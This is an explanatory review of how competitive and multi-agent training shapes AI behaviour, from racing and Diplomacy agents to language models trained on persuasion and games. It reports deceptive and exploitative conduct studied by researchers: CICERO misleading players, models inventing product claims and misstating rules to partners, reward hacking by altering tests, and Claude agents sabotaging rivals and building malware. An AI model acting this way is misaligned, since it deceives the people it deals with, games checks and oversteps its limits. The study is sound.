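Training produced thousands of saved agents, and the last one was usually not the best. Even after overall performance stopped improving, an agent could get slightly better at one manoeuvre and slightly worse at another from one save to the next. The developers narrowed the choice in several steps:

1. They kept the agents with the best trade-offs between lap time, leaving the course and collisions.
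2. They tested these on a set of specific skills, such as starting a race and using another car's slipstream.
3. A committee reviewed the results, plots and videos, and picked a small group that seemed competitive and well behaved.
4. The chosen agents raced one another, and the committee compared their scores and collisions.
5. The finalists raced against test drivers at Polyphony Digital, whose opinions counted in the final decision.

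The last step revealed problems that did not appear in races between agents. Eight copies of Sophy could get through the first bends at Sarthe fairly smoothly, but races with people always involved a fair amount of bumping there. For the October race, the developers therefore used one agent for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The leading Sophy still collided with a human driver in the first bends and fell to last place, but it recovered and won. In a friendly rematch straight afterwards, the developers used the starting agent for the whole race and got similar results.

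One reviewer objected that the project relied on human guidance almost everywhere, from the reward to the final choice of agent. The developers replied that this reliance was one of the project's lessons, because when a system has to respect social norms, people must judge whether it does.

#### How much the victory proves

In October, a combination of measures was enough to produce an agent that beat these drivers without being disqualified, but the victory doesn't show how much each measure contributed. The developers acknowledged in the *Peer Review File* that a single race is not statistically significant. In their internal tests, the October agents consistently beat the July ones.

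There is also little sign that Sophy made contact with human drivers less often. At Sarthe in October, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. With so few incidents, a single steward's decision could change the comparison with July. Sophy's results improved more clearly, as the agents scored far more points without a marked increase in penalties.

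### Later agents in Gran Turismo 7

Sophy later appeared as an opponent in Gran Turismo 7. Peter Wurman, who led the project, told GamesBeat that earlier computer drivers were very predictable because they tried to follow a set line at set speeds. A driver that reacts to the player can make a race better, but it can also spoil the race in more ways. The commercial release suggests that the studio found Sophy's driving acceptable, but it does not show how often Sophy hits ordinary players, who may drive less predictably than champions.

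Researchers still use simple collision penalties. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025) describes a reward that deducts a fixed amount for any contact with an opponent's car, plus an amount that grows with the square of the speed difference. As described, neither penalty depends on who caused the collision.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to automate writing the reward. They point out that people easily understand an instruction to win races "while maintaining good sportsmanship" but find it hard to turn into numbers. Their system asks a language model to write several reward functions as code and trains an agent with each of the most promising ones. A model that can interpret video then compares the resulting agents in pairs and picks the better one in each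 pair. A person comments on the overall winner, and the language model uses the comments to write the next set of rewards.

Training is expensive, so the system first discards rewards that conflict with earlier choices. It scores each one by

σ = (2P − n) / n

where n is the number of earlier comparisons and P is the number in which the new reward favours the same agent. A reward that agrees with 15 out of 20 comparisons scores 0.5, and one that agrees with half of them scores 0, no better than chance.

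Ma and colleagues report that the system produced agents competitive with Sophy. They tested it with one car on one track, and all the human feedback came from one member of the team. The method replaces much of the work of writing a formula with judging videos, which suits sportsmanship because stewards judge it the same way. But if the video model ranks a winner that nudged its rival off the road above other agents, the system will keep the reward that produced the nudge, and the filter will then favour similar rewards in later rounds.

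### Skill and style at Electronic Arts

Most game studios don't need agents that play at a champion's level. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) describe agents that the games company Electronic Arts trained to test its games and to play alongside or against customers. The researchers judge an agent by its skill, meaning how efficiently it completes its task, and by its style, loosely defined as how it engages with the game and what makes play enjoyable. Players may find an opponent with impossibly fast reactions unfair, and they soon get bored with one that always gives in.

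Skill is easier to measure than enjoyment. Before a game's release, the company can't observe whether customers enjoy playing with an agent, so it relies on the designers to play with it and say whether the experience is what they intended. Sophy's test drivers had a similar role, but they joined late, to choose among finished agents.

For an open-world shooting game, the researchers let designers shape an agent's style directly. The designers wanted several styles of play: an aggressive agent that tries to defeat its enemies, a sniper that waits for them in a good position, an explorer that looks around while avoiding combat, and a sneaky agent that pursues its objectives while avoiding combat.

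Zhao and colleagues decided against reinforcement learning here because it was unclear how to write a reward for a style, and training would have taken thousands of games. Instead, a designer plays in the desired style, and the agent learns statistically which actions the designer takes in which situations. Its input includes its own recent actions, which helps it preserve habits that can't be seen in a single moment of play. The designer can add demonstrations while the agent is playing, and one such session lasted about ten minutes.

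With learning from demonstrations, the designer doesn't have to decide how heavily to penalize an attack. A designer who wants a peaceful agent demonstrates peaceful play, and no competitive reward pushes the agent to look for loopholes. But the agent learns little about situations the designer never showed it. The researchers did not aim for any particular level of skill or for long-term plans, and they expected the agents to have only fairly shallow interactions with people. A racing agent that copied an average driver would presumably be polite enough, but it would not have beaten the drivers Sophy beat.

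### CICERO: planning that stays close to human play

CICERO, Meta's 2022 agent for Diplomacy, combined imitation of people with a search for strong moves. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players need allies, but no promise is binding, so they can betray each other at any time.

Self-play is a poor preparation for Diplomacy, because copies of an agent can settle on habits that human allies neither understand nor trust. Meta's research team described its alternative in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022). The planner starts from a model of what people do, trained on records of human games, and then shifts towards moves with a higher expected value:

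π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a human player would choose action a, u(a) is the action's estimated value given what the other players are likely to do, and λ sets how closely the planner follows human play. The symbol ∝ means that the planner scales the results to add up to 1. This policy maximises expected value minus λ times its distance from the human-like policy, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

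Suppose a player can keep or break a promise to an ally. People in this position keep it 90% of the time, and the estimated values are 0.5 for keeping it and 0.7 for breaking it.

| λ | Chance of keeping the promise | Chance of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

With a large λ, the planner plays much as people do, including their mistakes, while with a small λ it almost always takes the more valuable action. If people never choose an action, τ is zero and the planner never chooses it either, however valuable it looks. This excludes strange strategies like those the hide-and-seek agents discovered, but not betrayal, which is a normal part of human Diplomacy. The formula makes betrayal more likely than it is among people whenever betraying has the higher estimated value.

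CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of its human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The result shows that the planner and the human model together worked with people, but because Meta entered only one agent, it doesn't show how the planner would have done without the human model.

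#### Was CICERO honest?

Meta's researchers wrote that they had designed CICERO to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Its language model based each message on the moves currently planned for CICERO and the recipient. But the planner could choose different moves after CICERO sent the message, and the formula above gives promises no weight of their own. Another filter blocked messages likely to hurt CICERO's position, for example by revealing an attack to its target.

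*AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) disputes the claim that CICERO was honest. In one example, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend that sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. A later change of plan can't explain this, because CICERO made the agreement with Germany before it reassured England. In another game, after an outage, CICERO told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

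Park and colleagues define deception by its effects, as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, so their charge doesn't require CICERO to have intentions. These messages were failures by Meta's own standard, because it had set out to build an honest agent. A human player could be excused for sending them, since Diplomacy players expect lies, just as poker players expect bluffs. Because the examples were selected, they show that CICERO could mislead people but not how often it did.

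Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied CICERO's conduct more systematically in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran about two dozen new games between CICERO and people, totalling more than 200 hours of human play, and compared what players said with what they did. CICERO consistently outplayed the human players but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. It won mainly through strong moves, so better control over its messages might have weakened its play only slightly.

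## Language models in competition: training experiments and observations

Meta built CICERO for a single game. Many newer agents, such as SIMA 2, run on a general-purpose language model that may also write code or answer customers' emails. If such a model learns a ruthless habit through competition, the habit might appear in work unrelated to the game.

Researchers have studied language models in competition in two ways. Some place a trained model in a simulated world and observe what it does. Others train a model to compete and compare its behaviour before and after, and only this method can show that competing changed the model.

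### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from descriptions of real products, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each of whom read two competing messages, commented on them and picked one.

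The experiments used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. Neither method uses a numerical reward, but both make the winning text more likely, much as reinforcement learning does.

El and Zou applied the methods to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives some of the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

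| Model and task | Gain in win rate | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

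Both models also used populist rhetoric more often in campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media. All these changes occurred even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

One pitch shows how training could favour made-up details. It described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could like the detail but could not check it. As with firing a shot in Gathering, making a false claim brought no direct penalty.

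The increases sound larger in relative terms. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, or about 32 more posts in 1,024. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. Deception did not become habitual in these models, but even a small increase could matter to a company that sends millions of messages.

El and Zou's best-known figures also combine results from different training runs. In their abstract, they pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14% comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The social media figures come from a single run.

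The evidence is mixed on whether success caused the deception. On social media, Llama won more often while spreading less disinformation. In sales, rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's win rate by less than 0.1 points, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, so the extra deception hardly helped it win. Some of the increase may come from further training itself. Researchers could check this by training another copy of the model on randomly chosen messages instead of the winning ones.

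The results also depended on the choice of audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but on average disinformation in the election task did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

The rates are also low enough for the checker's mistakes to matter. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human judgement on 20 messages for each kind of harm. The two mostly agreed, but 20 messages are too few to show whether GPT-4o wrongly flags one harmless message in fifty, and that error rate would exceed some of the rates in the table.

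The persuasion the models learned also worked on people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. This doesn't show that false claims caused the preference. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and may penalise fabrications, which could reduce the problem.

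El and Zou suggest checking for misconduct both during and after training, but warn that no set of checks will catch every kind. For example, a developer could discard any winning pitch that contains an invented detail. Some companies already restrict what customers may train a model to do. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election task, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

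El and Zou call their result emergent misalignment, but they tested each model on the kind of task it had trained on. The experiment therefore shows a side effect within a task, but doesn't show whether the effect spreads to other tasks.

### Greedy play between language models

In the sales task, the models deceive customers. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studied how models learn to treat each other. Because language models pick up a good deal of human cooperation from their earlier training, one might expect them to resist the greedy policies that small networks learn in social dilemmas.

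The researchers trained several open models on three two-player games, using ordinary reinforcement learning and self-play. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral labels for the moves, so that the models would not simply repeat material about the game from their training data. In another, players divided hats, books and balls without talking.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, includes conversation. In each round, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The players then divide ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims.

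If both players are honest about their hands and let the one with the winning hand take all ten coins, that player gets 100 points and the other gets 0, an average of 50. If both claim all ten coins, each receives five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. Over many rounds each player holds the winning hand about equally often, so both do better by letting the winning hand take everything.

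Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them started out more cooperative and drifted towards defection. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before returning to it, while the Llama and Gemma models moved directly to greedy play. This is strong evidence that the training caused the greed, because it appeared in several model families and the researchers could compare each model with its earlier behaviour.

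In self-play on Trust-and-Split, the models reported their hands truthfully and then claimed all the coins anyway. But when Piche and colleagues trained a model against a fixed partner, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with little time to reason, the trained model sometimes misstated the rules. Holding scissors against rock, it would write that scissors beat rock and that the partner should therefore claim less. The partner accepted this. The difference probably arose because lying can win coins from a partner that accepts false claims, but not from one that claims every coin regardless.

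Developers who test an agent only against copies of itself could therefore miss its ability to deceive. In a single run against another finished model, GPT-5 nano, the trained agent learned a similar kind of exploitation.

### Skills that carry over from games

Greed learned with coins might affect a model's other work, depending on how far game training carries over. There is good evidence that some skills carry over. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models through self-play on noughts and crosses, simplified poker and a simple negotiation game. All three games were zero-sum, and the models earned reward only for the final result.

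The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The average score of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although its training included no test problems. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached only 39.7%. Training on poker alone raised the score to 43.4%.

To find out which reasoning habits had carried over from the games to mathematics, Liu and colleagues used another language model to classify the written reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis (working through the possibilities one at a time) appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematical solutions. Calculations of expected value, which weigh each outcome by its probability, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. Habits seem to carry over more fully when they suit many kinds of problems.

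Qwen3-4B-Base may have improved partly by learning to give usable answers. It had not learned to follow instructions before the game training, and it won only 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training on the three other games, it won 99.8%. A version that had learned to follow instructions but not to play these games won 97.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, which could already follow instructions, improved by just 2 points on the reasoning tests.

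Competitive training can improve a model at an unfamiliar game of deception. In Truth and Deception, which was not part of the training, the model trained on all three games won 84.0% of the time against Gemini. The base model had won 49.6%, and the instruction-following version 75.5%. But Liu and colleagues measured reasoning and winning, not honesty, and a model that gets better at deceiving in a game will not necessarily be dishonest in other tasks.

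Winning does not always teach a model the skill a game requires. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) examines games with hidden roles, where players try to work out who is on which side and steer the group's votes. Rewarding only the final result did not reliably improve the models, because a win or a loss gives little information about which remarks contributed to it. The models improved when the researchers also rewarded them for reading and influencing other players.

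Human evaluators rated the resulting behaviour higher for strategy, persuasiveness and social usefulness. Influencing others in a hidden-role game often means misleading them, so a developer who adds such rewards should know that they may reinforce deception. Separate tests would be needed to find out whether the model also misleads people outside the game.

### From one kind of misconduct to others

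Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is trained on something narrow. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which reviews this work, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that humans should be enslaved. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen models.

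Those models learned by copying examples, while an agent in a game finds its own tricks because they raise its reward. A closer comparison is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut that its designers did not intend. The boat that circled in a lagoon did this, and a model that writes code might do it by altering the tests its program has to pass.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied such shortcuts in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), training models on coding tasks that the company had used in real training. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), models that discovered the hacks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. The models were not competing with other agents, but the finding matters here because it links a habit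 learned through reward in one setting to misconduct in others.

The spread is not inevitable. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported some emergent misalignment when they studied the effect outside Anthropic's own training tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned several hacks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments. Its tendency to seek reward where it was easy to get carried over, but it did not become more harmful in general.

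Anthropic's models had learned from artificial documents about reward hacking as well as from reinforcement learning, while the model whose hacking didn't spread to other misconduct had learned its hacks through reinforcement learning alone. The documents may have linked hacking with other misconduct, so that rewarding hacking strengthened both. The training tasks presumably differed as well, so the comparison can't show whether the documents caused the broader misconduct.

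#### Permission as a remedy

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that the exploit was permitted reduced the spread of misbehaviour to other situations. This technique, called inoculation prompting, changes what else the model learns along with the exploit, even though it permits the behaviour developers want to avoid.

If a model earns reward by altering the tests for its program when the prompt forbids this, each reward reinforces both altering tests and ignoring instructions. When the prompt allows it, the model can learn to alter tests without learning to ignore instructions. It still learns the exploit, so developers would also have to fix the tests.

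The same idea might be useful in games. A developer training a model to play poker could state in the prompt that bluffing is part of the game, so that the model is less likely to treat deception as acceptable elsewhere. This extrapolates from coding tasks and still needs to be tested in games.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model might pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. Developers of a poker-playing model should therefore include tests that mention cards, bets or opponents in otherwise ordinary work, such as negotiating a real contract.

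Another remedy is to penalise the trained model for diverging from the original, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. CICERO's planner used the same measure to stay close to human play. El and Zou cite research by Kaczér and colleagues in which this penalty reduced misalignment but also worsened performance.

None of these experiments trained a model to attack rivals in a game and then tested how it behaved on other tasks. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same competitive game, with only one copy able to attack rivals. Researchers would then give both copies the same tasks in an office or a shared software project. If only the copy that had learned to attack obstructed its colleagues, that would show the habit had carried over from the game.

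### Rewarding moral moves

Developers can also try to train good habits that carry over to other situations. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards based on moral philosophy. In the game, each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator 0.

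They compared four rewards:

- The selfish reward is the model's own points.
- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points.
- The deontological reward, named after theories that judge actions by rules, deducts ξ points when the model defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. Other moves earn nothing.
- The combined reward is the model's own points minus the same deduction.

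The payoffs show what each reward favours in a single round. Whatever the opponent does now, defecting brings the model 1 point more than cooperating and costs the opponent 3. With an illustrative ξ of 3, the model's gain from defecting is as follows:

| Reward | Opponent cooperated last time | Opponent defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | +1 | +1 |
| Utilitarian | −2 | −2 |
| Deontological | −3 | 0 |
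| Combined | −2 | +1 |

The utilitarian reward favours cooperating with everybody, even a partner that always defects. The deontological reward discourages defecting against cooperators but favours neither move against defectors. The combined reward favours copying the opponent's last move (tit-for-tat), as long as ξ is greater than 1. It therefore permits retaliation, which a simple ban on defection would forbid, but not a first attack.

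Tennant and colleagues report that the model learned moral strategies from these rewards, and that moral fine-tuning could also make a selfishly trained model give up its selfish strategy. They call this "unlearning", meaning a change in priorities rather than the removal of knowledge, so a model that has stopped defecting may still know how to defect.

Some of the strategies carried over to other games with small payoff tables. This is encouraging, but the new games closely resemble the training game. An agent answering a customer's email has no table showing what each reply is worth to both sides. The training prompt also asked which move would achieve the highest score, although the moral rewards sometimes favoured a different move. A model trained this way may learn how to treat such questions in a payoff table, but little about what to do when a manager asks for higher sales.

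The rule also looks back only one round, so a slow betrayal breaks the rule only once. If the betrayal is worth more than ξ, the combined reward still favours it, as it would with a fixed penalty for hits.

*MoralReason* (2025) uses written scenarios instead of payoff tables. It defines a test of whether a model trained to follow a chosen moral framework applies that framework to new scenarios. During the test, the model receives little more than an instruction to be a helpful assistant. A prompt that described the framework could produce the desired answers even if the training had failed.

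### Teaching reciprocity

Piche and colleagues tried to correct greed without giving the model a moral rule. Their method, Advantage Alignment, changes how strongly training reinforces each move. The advantage of a move is the difference between the return that followed it and the average return in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at time t with

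A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

Here A¹ is the agent's advantage, A² is its partner's, γ is the discount factor, and β weights the added term. The sum runs over the agent's earlier moves k, so it measures how well the game has recently gone for the agent.

Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. Ordinary training would discourage it. With β and γ set to 1, if the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and training encourages the move. If they add up to −2, the total is −7, and training discourages the move more strongly than ordinary training would. The agent learns to help its partner when its own earlier advantages add up to a large enough positive number, and to stop when they don't.

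The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for greedy agents, agents trained with a common reward and agents trained with Advantage Alignment.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Common reward | Common reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Common reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
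| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Common reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents with a common reward did best among themselves, but greedy partners exploited them badly, as in Melting Pot. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some benefits of cooperation but were much harder to exploit. They also took somewhat more than their share from partners that always cooperated. A developer who wants an agent to treat trusting customers fairly would need a further safeguard.

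Piche and colleagues then froze these agents and trained new, selfish ones against them. The new agents learned to cooperate because the frozen ones retaliated against greed. In this case a partner's behaviour was enough to restrain a selfish agent, which partners with fixed habits had failed to do in earlier experiments.

When the researchers removed the added term but kept a pool of past opponents, the agents became greedy in every run. This supports the view that such a pool makes an agent robust without making it cooperative. The pool still helped in the game with hats, books and balls, where agents trained without it became greedy even with the added term. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not well in the other two games.

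The method isn't reliable yet, as two of eight runs still produced greedy agents. If those two scored 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46, so the mean of 41.6 isn't typical of either group. A developer would have to test several trained agents and discard the greedy ones. Training also requires access to the partner's advantages, although running the finished agent does not. With another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text, though the researchers had not adjusted the settings for it. All the games had only two players.

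### Watching finished agents

Developers already run agents side by side outside such experiments. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) starts from the expectation that agents will increasingly meet in shared software projects and markets. Existing institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is sufficient, which may not hold for groups of fast agents.

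In a study published in August, agents based on Anthropic's Claude models clashed over shared work. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* describes agents that stopped one another's programs, disabled rivals' accounts and built self-replicating malware. These actions count as aggression regardless of the agents' state of mind.

A record of the agents' actions can't show what caused the clash, because at least three explanations would fit it:

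- Training may have taught the model to remove whatever stands between it and a finished task.
- The prompt may have given each agent a separate job on the same files. Disabling an agent that keeps changing those files could then be an effective, if drastic, way to follow instructions.
- The model may have been playing a part. It has learned from a great many stories about rival hackers and hostile machines, and a situation that resembles one may lead it to continue the story.

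To separate these, researchers have to change one thing at a time and repeat the run:

| Change | What fewer attacks would suggest |
|---|---|
| Give the agents one shared goal instead of separate jobs | The prompt contributed |
| Use a version of the model from before its reinforcement learning | That training contributed |
| Describe the situation in dry technical terms, without rivals or threats | Role-play contributed |

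Even then, an earlier version of the model may attack less because it is less capable, as may have been true of the small networks in Gathering. The causes can also combine, for example if training produces a tendency that only certain prompts bring out. Three agents that fight in one run count as a single observation, since each reacts to the others.

There is evidence that wording alone can have a large effect on models' behaviour. El and Zou cite research in which emotional pressure or immersion in a story brought out misaligned behaviour without any further training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) places finished models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game where players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. It systematically varies the moral context, the opponent's behaviour and whether an agent risks being eliminated. Even when the moral context was explicit,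 the models often failed to act accordingly, especially when doing so lowered their payoff. Such comparisons can show how a finished model responds to its circumstances, but not which part of its training made it respond that way.

Peaceful behaviour is just as hard to interpret. In October 2026, four of Google DeepMind's Gemini agents cooperated to finish the building and survival game Minecraft while a fifth watched for cheating. The four shared a goal, so none stood to gain by hindering the others, and the monitor may have affected their behaviour. To find out whether they would also cooperate when their goals conflicted, DeepMind would have to give them such goals and run the game with and without the monitor.

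In Anthropic's Project EVE, the researchers ordered the sabotage, so it is no evidence of learned aggression.

Outsiders can test how a prompt affects any model they can access, but they can rarely test the effect of training, because the developer does not usually share earlier versions of the model or records of what it was rewarded for.

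## Inspection: what can be seen of the learning process

An agent's developer usually has checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training, while outsiders usually do not. The developer can use them to find out which behaviour is becoming more common, what in the reward or the world is driving it, and whether the agent has learned the intended goal or a stand-in that earned the same reward. Counting what the agent does can reveal a trend and often its cause. To learn which goal the agent has, researchers have also begun to look inside the network.

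### Measuring conduct at every checkpoint

An agent's return is a poor measure of how it behaves. In the shared-apple game, a lone agent's return rose steadily with training, but agents in a group became more skilled while collecting less. Perolat and colleagues noted that they could not have detected such changes by tracking individual rewards alone. Aggression can be even harder to notice, because the attacker's return goes up.

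Suppose that a developer tests each checkpoint of an agent in 1,000 rounds of the scarce apple world, always against the same peaceful partner. Each attack moves 5 apples from the partner to the agent. In this invented run, the attack rate doubles from one checkpoint to the next:

| Checkpoint | Rounds with an attack | Agent's apples per round | Partner's apples per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7.55 | 7.45 |
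| 2 | 2% | 7.60 | 7.40 |
| 3 | 4% | 7.70 | 7.30 |
| 4 | 8% | 7.90 | 7.10 |
| 5 | 16% | 8.30 | 6.70 |
| 6 | 32% | 9.10 | 5.90 |
| 7 | 64% | 10.70 | 4.30 |

Between the first and fourth checkpoints, the attack rate grows eightfold, but the combined score stays at 15 and the agent's return rises by less than 5%, a rise that a developer could easily mistake for better picking. A rule that halts training when the attack rate doubles twice in a row would stop this run at checkpoint 3, when 96% of rounds are still peaceful.

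The partner's apple count is also worth recording because it reveals harm not defined as an attack, such as blocking the gateway to the field. Measures of inequality react more slowly. The equality score that Perolat and colleagues used, 1 minus the Gini coefficient, would fall only from 0.997 to 0.973 over the first four checkpoints.

Small tests can miss the early rise. If the true attack rate is 2%, 100 rounds have a 13% chance of containing no attacks. Over 1,000 rounds, the developer can expect about 20 attacks at checkpoint 2 and 40 at checkpoint 3, a difference well above what chance usually produces.

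Random actions can also distort the count of attacks. The agents in the shared-apple game had eight actions and still acted at random in one step out of ten late in training, so they fired by accident about 12 times in a game of 1,000 steps. At the start, when every action was random, they fired about 125 times. Attacks can therefore seem to decline early in training only because the agents act at random less often. Developers can avoid this by switching off random actions during tests.

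None of this helps if a strategy appears suddenly between two checkpoints, as may happen when an agent discovers a trick like riding on boxes. The developer can at least go back to the last checkpoint without the strategy and resume training with a different reward.

### Finding the cause of a rise

Checkpoints also reduce the training needed to find out why attacks are increasing. The developer of the agent in the table could continue training four copies of checkpoint 3, one with more apples, one with a shorter removal time, one with a penalty for hits and one with no change. If attacks level off only in the copy with more apples, scarcity is probably causing them. Since luck affects training, each change needs several runs.

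Agents' incentives can change during training even when the rules stay the same. Perolat and colleagues took policies from different points in training and compared groups with different numbers of shooters. After 500 games, each agent that switched from shooting to not shooting lowered the returns of all the others. After 3,000 games, if more than five agents were already not shooting, another switch raised the returns of the remaining shooters and lowered those of the non-shooters. The reward and the map were the same, but the agents had become more skilled. A penalty calculated from an early checkpoint may therefore be wrong for a later one.

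### Reading a network with a probe

Two agents can behave identically in every test but differently elsewhere. To look for such differences, researchers examine a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an observation. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the game from these numbers.

A developer might want to know, for example, whether a Gathering agent registers that its rival is in the line of fire. The developer would

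1. let the agent play and record the 32 activations of its second hidden layer at each step,
2. label each step by whether the rival was in the beam's path,
3. fit a probe to most of these examples, and
4. test it on games that it has not seen.

The probe computes

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₃₂h₃₂ + b)

where the h's are the activations, the w's and b are the numbers fitted in the third step, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The agent's own network does not change.

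The probe has to predict better from the activations than an identical probe does from the network's input picture, because that picture already shows where the rival is. The probe also has to be simple, because, as *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) explains, a more powerful one may learn to compute the answer itself instead of reading what the network has already computed.

### The order in which AlphaZero learned chess

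*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applied this method across a whole training run. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess through self-play, without human games. The researchers took concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and added 116 of their own. For each concept, they trained probes on every layer at many checkpoints, typically with 100,000 positions from human games. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers.

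Many concepts became much easier to read at around 32,000 of the million training steps. To see which concepts mattered to AlphaZero's play, the researchers also tried to predict its evaluation of a position from a handful of them:

| Training steps | Development |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material (the value of the pieces on the board) begins to predict the evaluation |
| 25,000–60,000 | Recognisable opening play develops |
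| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict the evaluation |
| After 128,000 | The weights of individual pieces settle near their conventional values |

A second training run produced very similar timing. AlphaZero's final habits were less predictable. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs came to prefer one reply for Black with a probability of about 90%, and the other two preferred a different reply almost as strongly. The two replies are about equally good. This suggests that a developer studying aggression might learn from one run roughly when agents start to register threats, but should not assume that the next run will settle on the same habits. Where attacking and sharing bring similar rewards, chance could determine which one agents come to prefer.

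The probes could read several concepts easily in the early layers but much less easily in later ones, so a probe of only the last layer would have missed them. They could never read some concepts about pawns, though AlphaZero may still have represented these in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up. No one can write a probe for a concept that has no name, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that do not occur in human games. A probe for shooting would likewise have missed the hide-and-seek trick of walling in the seekers.

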